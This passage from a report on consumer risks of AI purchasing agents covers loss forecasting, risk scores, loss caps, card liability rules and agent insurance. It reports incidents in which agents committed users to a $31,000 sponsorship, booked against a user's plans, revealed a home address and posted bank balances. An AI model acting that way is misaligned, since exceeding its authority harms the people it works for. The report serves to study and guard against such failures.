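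No choice of score makes up for a kind of danger that is missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. They believe this is the method's first use outside language models. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the rest had none. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no traps, while the 1,920 layouts in the simulated deployment almost always included some. When the test set had no traps, the line fitted to it did not show how badly the agent would do on layouts with traps.

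The problem also appeared outside this artificial game. On real user messages marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all 11 language models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the agent so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In the grid game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, and the agent's worst result also improved. But training can make an agent predictable by making it worse. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, one version of the training without safeguards made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising the risk.

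These agents moved around a grid or guarded a password, and no published work appears to have forecast an agent's financial losses this way. If a vendor offers such a forecast, a high figure is a good reason to reject the agent or investigate further. The reliability of a low figure depends on the test set, so the buyer should ask which kinds of contract, seller and payment the set included.

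## How to score agents, cap losses and decide who pays

Inspecting a few dozen jobs can reveal an agent's exposure to large losses, but buyers seldom see the results because vendors publish win rates and average savings instead. A more useful report would fit in a small table.

### What to publish instead of a win rate

The table covers agents A and B after 50 clean jobs each. As in the inspection example, B takes an exposure in one in five jobs, and one in 200 of those exposures costs the user $30,000.

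| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs since the last change of model, instructions or powers | 50 | 50 |
| Average result | $40 saved | $60 saved |
| Worst result so far | $40 saved | $60 saved |
| Upper limit on the loss probability, 95% confidence | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Jobs with an exposure | 0 | 10 |
| Most that one job could cost the user | Nothing beyond the bill | $30,000 |

Only the last two rows give a reason to prefer A, and both come from reading the agreements. The upper limit is a reminder that a clean record doesn't prove safety. The worst result needs its own row because an average can hide it. The Princeton researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability figure for the same reason.

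A buyer can combine the rows into a score by charging the agent for each exposure:

adjusted average = (total saved − exposures × chance that an exposure ends in a loss × size of the loss) / jobs

For B, this gives ($3,000 − 10 × 1/200 × $30,000) / 50, or $30 a job. A's score stays at $40 a job. After 50 clean jobs, the score ranks the two correctly and is within a few cents of B's true expected value.

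A buyer who has no source for the 1 in 200 rate can still work out the break-even rate. B saved an extra $1,000 by accepting ten exposures, or $100 for each, so it beats A only if fewer than about 1 exposure in 300 ends in the loss. A lawyer who has seen many such clauses may be able to judge whether the rate is likely to be that low.

Some protections have a market price, which makes the charge easier to set. If an agent saves a driver $200 a year by lowering the liability limit, and the insurer charges $200 a year more for the higher limit, the adjusted saving is zero. A driver who wants less cover can tell the agent so and count the full $200.

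A vendor whose exposures count against it has a reason to define "exposure" narrowly. It should publish its definition and let an outsider read a random sample of the agreements.

### Scores that penalize large losses

Investors have scores that give rare large losses more weight than an average does. One is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average result in the worst cases. The user first chooses a share q of jobs, such as the worst 1%, and then averages the results in that share. For an agent that gains g in an ordinary job and loses L with a probability p no larger than q,

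CVaR = ((q − p) × g − p × L) / q

In 1,000 typical jobs, B's ten worst results are nine savings of $60 and one loss of $30,000, so its CVaR at 1% is −$2,946, compared with +$40 for A. Value at risk, an older measure, is only the result at the boundary of the worst 1%, which for B is a saving of $60. An agent can therefore pass a value-at-risk test by making its losses rarer than the chosen share.

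CVaR depends heavily on q. For B it is −$541 at 5% and −$30,000 at 0.1%, so a vendor should choose q before it sees the results. CVaR also ignores every job outside the worst share. An agent with B's risk that saved $200 in an ordinary job would still have a very bad CVaR at 1%, although many users would want it. Vendors should therefore report CVaR beside the average, as a measure of danger.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, combined gains and dangers in a single score. They designed it so that a fund manager without skill can't expect to raise it by gambling:

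score = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln(average of ((1 + r) / (1 + rf))^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the fund's return in one period, rf is the return on a safe investment, Δt is the length of the period in years, and ρ sets how heavily the score penalizes risk. To adapt it to an agent, treat each job as one period, ignore interest, and let r be the result of the job divided by the user's wealth. Multiplying the score by that wealth gives the sure amount per job that the user should find about as good as the agent. With ρ = 3, the results are:

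| User's wealth | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $40 a job | $29 a job |
| $100,000 | $40 a job | $8 a job |
| $50,000 | $40 a job | −$71 a job |

For someone with only $30,000, B's score is minus infinity, because no saving makes up for a chance of losing everything.

These figures use B's true odds. In a clean record of 50 jobs, B scores $60 for every user in the table. The guarantee against manipulation applies to the average score over all the records an agent might produce. For a user with $100,000, that average is about $8, because B scores $60 in 95% of 50-job trials and about −$970 or worse in the rest. A buyer who saw thousands of trials would rank B correctly, but a buyer with only one trial will probably see a score of $60.

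No other formula can do better with the same data. After 50 clean jobs, B has the same list of results as a hypothetical agent C that saves $60 on every job and never causes a loss. Any formula that uses only this list gives both agents the same score, so if it rejects B, it also rejects C, the best of the three agents. B and C differ in their exposures, which the list doesn't include.

### How a loss cap shortens the test

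A loss cap is an enforced limit on what one job, or a series of jobs, can cost the user. Suppose a cap holds B's worst loss to $500 and leaves its savings unchanged. The number of clean jobs needed to show that B beats A becomes

3 × ($60 + $500) / $20 = 84

| Most that one job can cost | Clean jobs to show that B beats A | Years at 50 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 4,500 | 90 |
| $5,000 | 759 | 15 |
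| $500 | 84 | 1.7 |
| $273 | 50 | 1 |

The cap also makes B the better agent. Reducing its loss from $30,000 to $500 raises its expected value from $29.94 to $59.44 a job, compared with A's $40. With the cap, the user also no longer has to guess how large the worst loss might be. A household can repeat an 84-job test after a major update, though the test may take longer than the model stays available.

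The cap may reduce B's average saving, because some companies will refuse a deal without the risky clause. If B loses every deal with an exposure, it saves $60 on four jobs in five, an average of $48 per job. Its average would fall to A's if it lost a third of its deals.

A cap on the total loss gives even stronger protection. If the agent can never cost the user more than $500 in total, nine jobs with B without a loss save $540, and after that the user can't end up worse off than without an agent. This holds whatever the loss probabilities are, and even if the jobs aren't independent, the model is updated or sellers are dishonest. But the cap must hold against everything the agent can do, and a user who puts another $500 into the account starts the risk again.

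### What gets past each kind of cap

| Measure | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit per purchase | The price of one purchase | Many small purchases, and promises to pay later |
| Separate account with a small balance | Everything the agent can pay from it | Debts under a contract |
| Approval above a threshold | Large commitments the system recognizes | Other ways of paying, and requests the user approves unread |
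| Cancellation period | Agreements the user checks in time | Final sales, and losses that come later |

None of the four limits what the agent can reveal.

A $100 limit per purchase still allows an agent to spend $5,000 over 50 jobs, and a seller who learned the limit could charge $99 every time. A monthly limit caps total spending, and so does a separate account. In an interview with Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, recommended a checking account with a limited balance and instant alerts. The account caps losses only if it can't be overdrawn or refill itself.

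An account balance limits what an agent can pay but not what it can promise. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to the $31,000 Davos sponsorship without paying for it, so a low balance would not have prevented the deal. Annica Benning, whose agent bought a bikini with store credit, had a milder case of the same problem. According to Mint, the agent booked a New York restaurant for an evening when it had information showing she had other plans. The booking exposed her to a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant agreed to waive when the agent asked.

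An approval rule based on price would miss that booking and most of B's exposures, so the threshold should apply to the most the user could owe, including fees and liability. In an American Express survey, 52% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent buying everyday, low-cost items, and 15% with one buying high-value items such as appliances. A household bill counts as an everyday, low-cost purchase even when its contract contains a $30,000 clause.

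The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) lists other reasons to stop and ask: an unusual merchant, an unusual amount or a new way of paying. Checking for a new way of paying would have caught Benning's bikini purchase. Goodwin also suggests software that reads the merchant's terms and warns the user about bad ones before the agent buys. Goodwin notes that asking the user to review the terms of every purchase would reduce the risk further but make the product less attractive.

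How much attention the user must give depends on how well the system chooses its questions. Suppose B asks only about exposures, which means ten questions a year at ten minutes each. A user who refuses all ten gives up $600 in savings and avoids $1,500 in expected losses, a gain of $900 for less than two hours' work. If B asks about all 50 jobs, the same protection takes more than eight hours. The user will also be more tempted to approve everything unread, which would remove the protection.

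The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would require vendors to offer such a choice. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer using an agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria, or none. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions a maximum price and time limits as criteria. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation.

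The article excludes financial services, which usually include insurance under EU consumer law, so an agent might not have to ask the user before switching them to a policy that covers less. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal, and its rules would apply only a year after it enters into force.

Cancellation periods help users who check what the agent has done. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, with exceptions such as hotel rooms booked for particular dates. This right does not protect a user who is sued two years after the agent accepted a liability clause, unless someone read the clause and withdrew within the 14 days.

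Money limits don't stop an agent from disclosing private information. Matt Robb's agent gave his home address to a stranger, and no refund or cancellation could undo that. Painter also recommends giving agents read-only access, but Shane Mac had done so and his agent still posted his bank balances to colleagues. It is safer to withhold information that the job doesn't require. For example, a seller who arranges to meet buyers at a café has no reason to give the agent a home address.

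### Who bears the loss in late 2026

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user usually pays first and then has to argue for a refund. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) treat purchases by an AI agent that the customer has authorized as the customer's own. The customer must check what the agent does and promptly report anything outside its permissions. Target judges disputes partly by the permissions in force at the time, so a customer who set narrow permissions has a better case. The terms ban agents that Target hasn't approved.

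A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that customers can still return purchases made through Google's Gemini under the usual policy (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). Returns help when an agent buys an unwanted product, but they don't release the customer from an unwanted contract.

Bank of America, Capital One and ING are among the banks that have given customers similar warnings about the permissions they give to shopping agents, according to KSL, a broadcaster in Salt Lake City. If the customer authorized the agent and it misunderstood, the customer may have to pay.

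Regulation E is the main US rule for debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the official commentary by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covers consumers who give someone else the means to make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

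The commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and doesn't mention software. Goodwin considers the question mostly settled for AI agents too, and says that users who share their login or card details must bear the cost of the resulting payments, with limited exceptions. But a Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) white paper describes the existing rules as having an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. Either way, a user whose agent goes wrong should notify the bank at once, because under the commentary the user remains liable until the bank knows.

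Credit cards give the user more grounds to dispute a purchase. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant then usually bears the loss, even if the agent caused the mistake.

Liability is least settled in disputes between users and the vendors of their agents. No statute decides these disputes, so Goodwin expects the result to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the vendor could reply that nobody stated it. Visa requires agent vendors to verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. Its rules of October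 24, 2026 added duties for these vendors but no separate dispute rules, according to Chargeflow, a company that handles card disputes for merchants.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to cover charges that result when a registered agent departs from a purchase the cardholder approved. This includes the full price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the error. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, and the company may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

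Kiplinger described this as protection that cardholders could already get, but American Express's page promises it "in the future" and says the full terms will follow. On October 13, 2026, the company published its method for recording a customer's instructions. No live service used it yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, told Musat (2026), in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*, that the company was adding to the existing liability model rather than redefining it.

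The table applies these rules to four kinds of loss. The entries are likely outcomes for a US consumer, and the facts of a case could change them.

| Loss | Debit card or transfer | Credit card | American Express's planned cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a different product from the one approved | User pays unless the seller takes it back | User can dispute it, and the merchant usually pays | Covered after an attempted return |
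| The product fits the instructions but disappoints | User pays unless the seller takes it back | User probably pays | Probably not covered |
| The agent accepts a clause that later costs $30,000 | User pays | User pays | Probably not covered |
| The agent reveals a home address | No payment to dispute | No payment to dispute | No charge to refund |

B's tail loss is in the third row. Card rules deal with disputed purchases, not debts that arise years later under a contract. American Express's cover has another gap for agents like B. If the user approved "a cheaper plan, at most $70 a month" and the agent found one, the agent followed the instruction, whatever else the contract contained.

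### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

Insurance could cover losses that card rules leave with the user. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money, pricing risk and paying claims when an agent does a job. The paper comes from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies that build services for agents. The standard is meant to settle in advance who pays if the agent fails, not to make the agent more reliable.

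1. The user and the company providing the agent sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the test of success and the deadlines for claims.
2. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone.
3. If the agent needs the user's own money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter estimates the risk. It quotes a premium for the user and may ask the provider to post collateral, much like the vendor deposits discussed earlier.
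4. If both accept, the system releases the money and the agent does the job. If either refuses, the job stops unless the user signs a statement accepting the full risk.
5. An evaluator compares the evidence, such as a bank receipt, with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the fee and recovers any collateral. If it failed, the user gets the fee back. For a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter also repays the loss up to an agreed limit, and the provider can lose its collateral.

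In the paper's example, a user, Andy, wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He puts a $2 fee in escrow and pays a $0.20 premium, and the provider posts $1 in collateral. Jobs that don't need the user's money in advance, such as preparing slides, use only the escrow.

The researchers tested the rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with the premium set by

premium = estimated failure probability × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + margin)

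With no margin and perfect estimates of the failure probability, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses were 61% lower than without an underwriter. The underwriter ended up insolvent, with a balance of −1,412. With a 10% margin, it finished with 3,419. With a 100% margin, only 12.6% of users chose cover, and the reduction in losses fell to 24%.

The 61% reduction overstates what users gained. The paper defines a user's loss as zero whenever cover is in force, so the figure leaves out premiums. It also counts every claim as paid, even those the underwriter could no longer afford. Part of the reduction came from jobs that never went ahead because some providers refused to post collateral.

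Hua and colleagues take the insolvency as proof that an underwriter needs a margin. They are right that it needs one, but a single run is weak evidence. Under their formula, an underwriter that knows every failure rate and adds no margin breaks even on average, so whether it ends one run above or below zero is luck. But if it keeps charging that price, it will eventually run out of money, however much it started with.

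Wrong estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter missed every risk, its premiums fell to nothing, 82% of jobs had cover and the underwriter ended at −67,483. User losses were lowest, down by up to 91%, in runs like this, where the underwriter charged far too little. A user who compares insurers only by price could therefore pick the one least able to pay claims.

### Why rare losses are hard to insure

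With a fair premium, the user could tell immediately that A is the better agent, without waiting for a loss or even completing 50 jobs. Full cover for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $30,000 costs $30 a job before any margin, which cuts the saving for B's user from $60 to $30. A's user needs no such cover and keeps $40.

Setting that premium requires knowing the loss probability, which was easy to estimate in the simulation. Its jobs failed 15% of the time on average, and each user judged the provider by 100 past jobs, which would typically include about 15 failures. With B, a user who looked at 100 past jobs would have a 90% chance of seeing no loss. Apart from the random error that the simulation adds for imperfect memory, a user who saw no loss would estimate the risk at zero and refuse cover at any price.

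The underwriter's mistakes also matter more when losses are rare. In the simulation, its estimate is

estimated probability = p × (1 − share of failures missed) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose it misses no failures but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a provider that fails 15% of the time, the estimated failure rate rises only to about 15.9%. B's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, which raises the premium without collateral from $30 to $330 a job, more than five times what B saves. An underwriter that instead used the rule of three after 50 clean jobs would have to assume a loss probability of up to 6% and charge $1,800.

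Pooled records can narrow the range. With about 500 losses in 500,000 independent jobs, the underwriter could put the fair premium between roughly $27 and $33. A $33 premium would cover 550 losses a year, and the chance of more than that would be about 1%.

That safety disappears if the losses share a cause. In the earlier case, each of 100 companies has a 1 in 51 chance of using a contract that harms about 255 users. The average number of losses is still about 500, but there is about a 31% chance that three or more companies use the contract, which would leave the underwriter with about 765 or more claims. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, devotes a chapter to it and argues that a healthy market will depend on technical underwriting and active prevention.

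Technical underwriting means examining the agent as well as its past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing cover from execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. It criticizes existing proposals for treating loss estimates as coming from outside the contract. The Agentic Risk Standard does this openly, and Hua and colleagues say the bottleneck is estimating risk rather than settling payments. For B, the logs would show an exposure in one job in five, and an underwriter could price that long before it had 500 losses to count.

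The standard would also need long claim periods to cover B. Its agreements set a deadline for claims, and a lawsuit two years later would miss a 90-day limit. The standard is also designed mainly for money that the user hands over before the job. Harms without an agreed price are even harder to cover, and Hua and colleagues leave privacy harm and defamation to future research, so a user in Robb's position would have no amount to claim.

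A user who has home or liability insurance should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers losses from contracts that an AI agent signs. Policies may cover or exclude these losses, and a policy that doesn't mention them may lead to a dispute. The user should ask about a specific loss, such as a $30,000 debt under a clause that the agent accepted without approval, because a general assurance about "AI errors" may cover only mistaken purchases.
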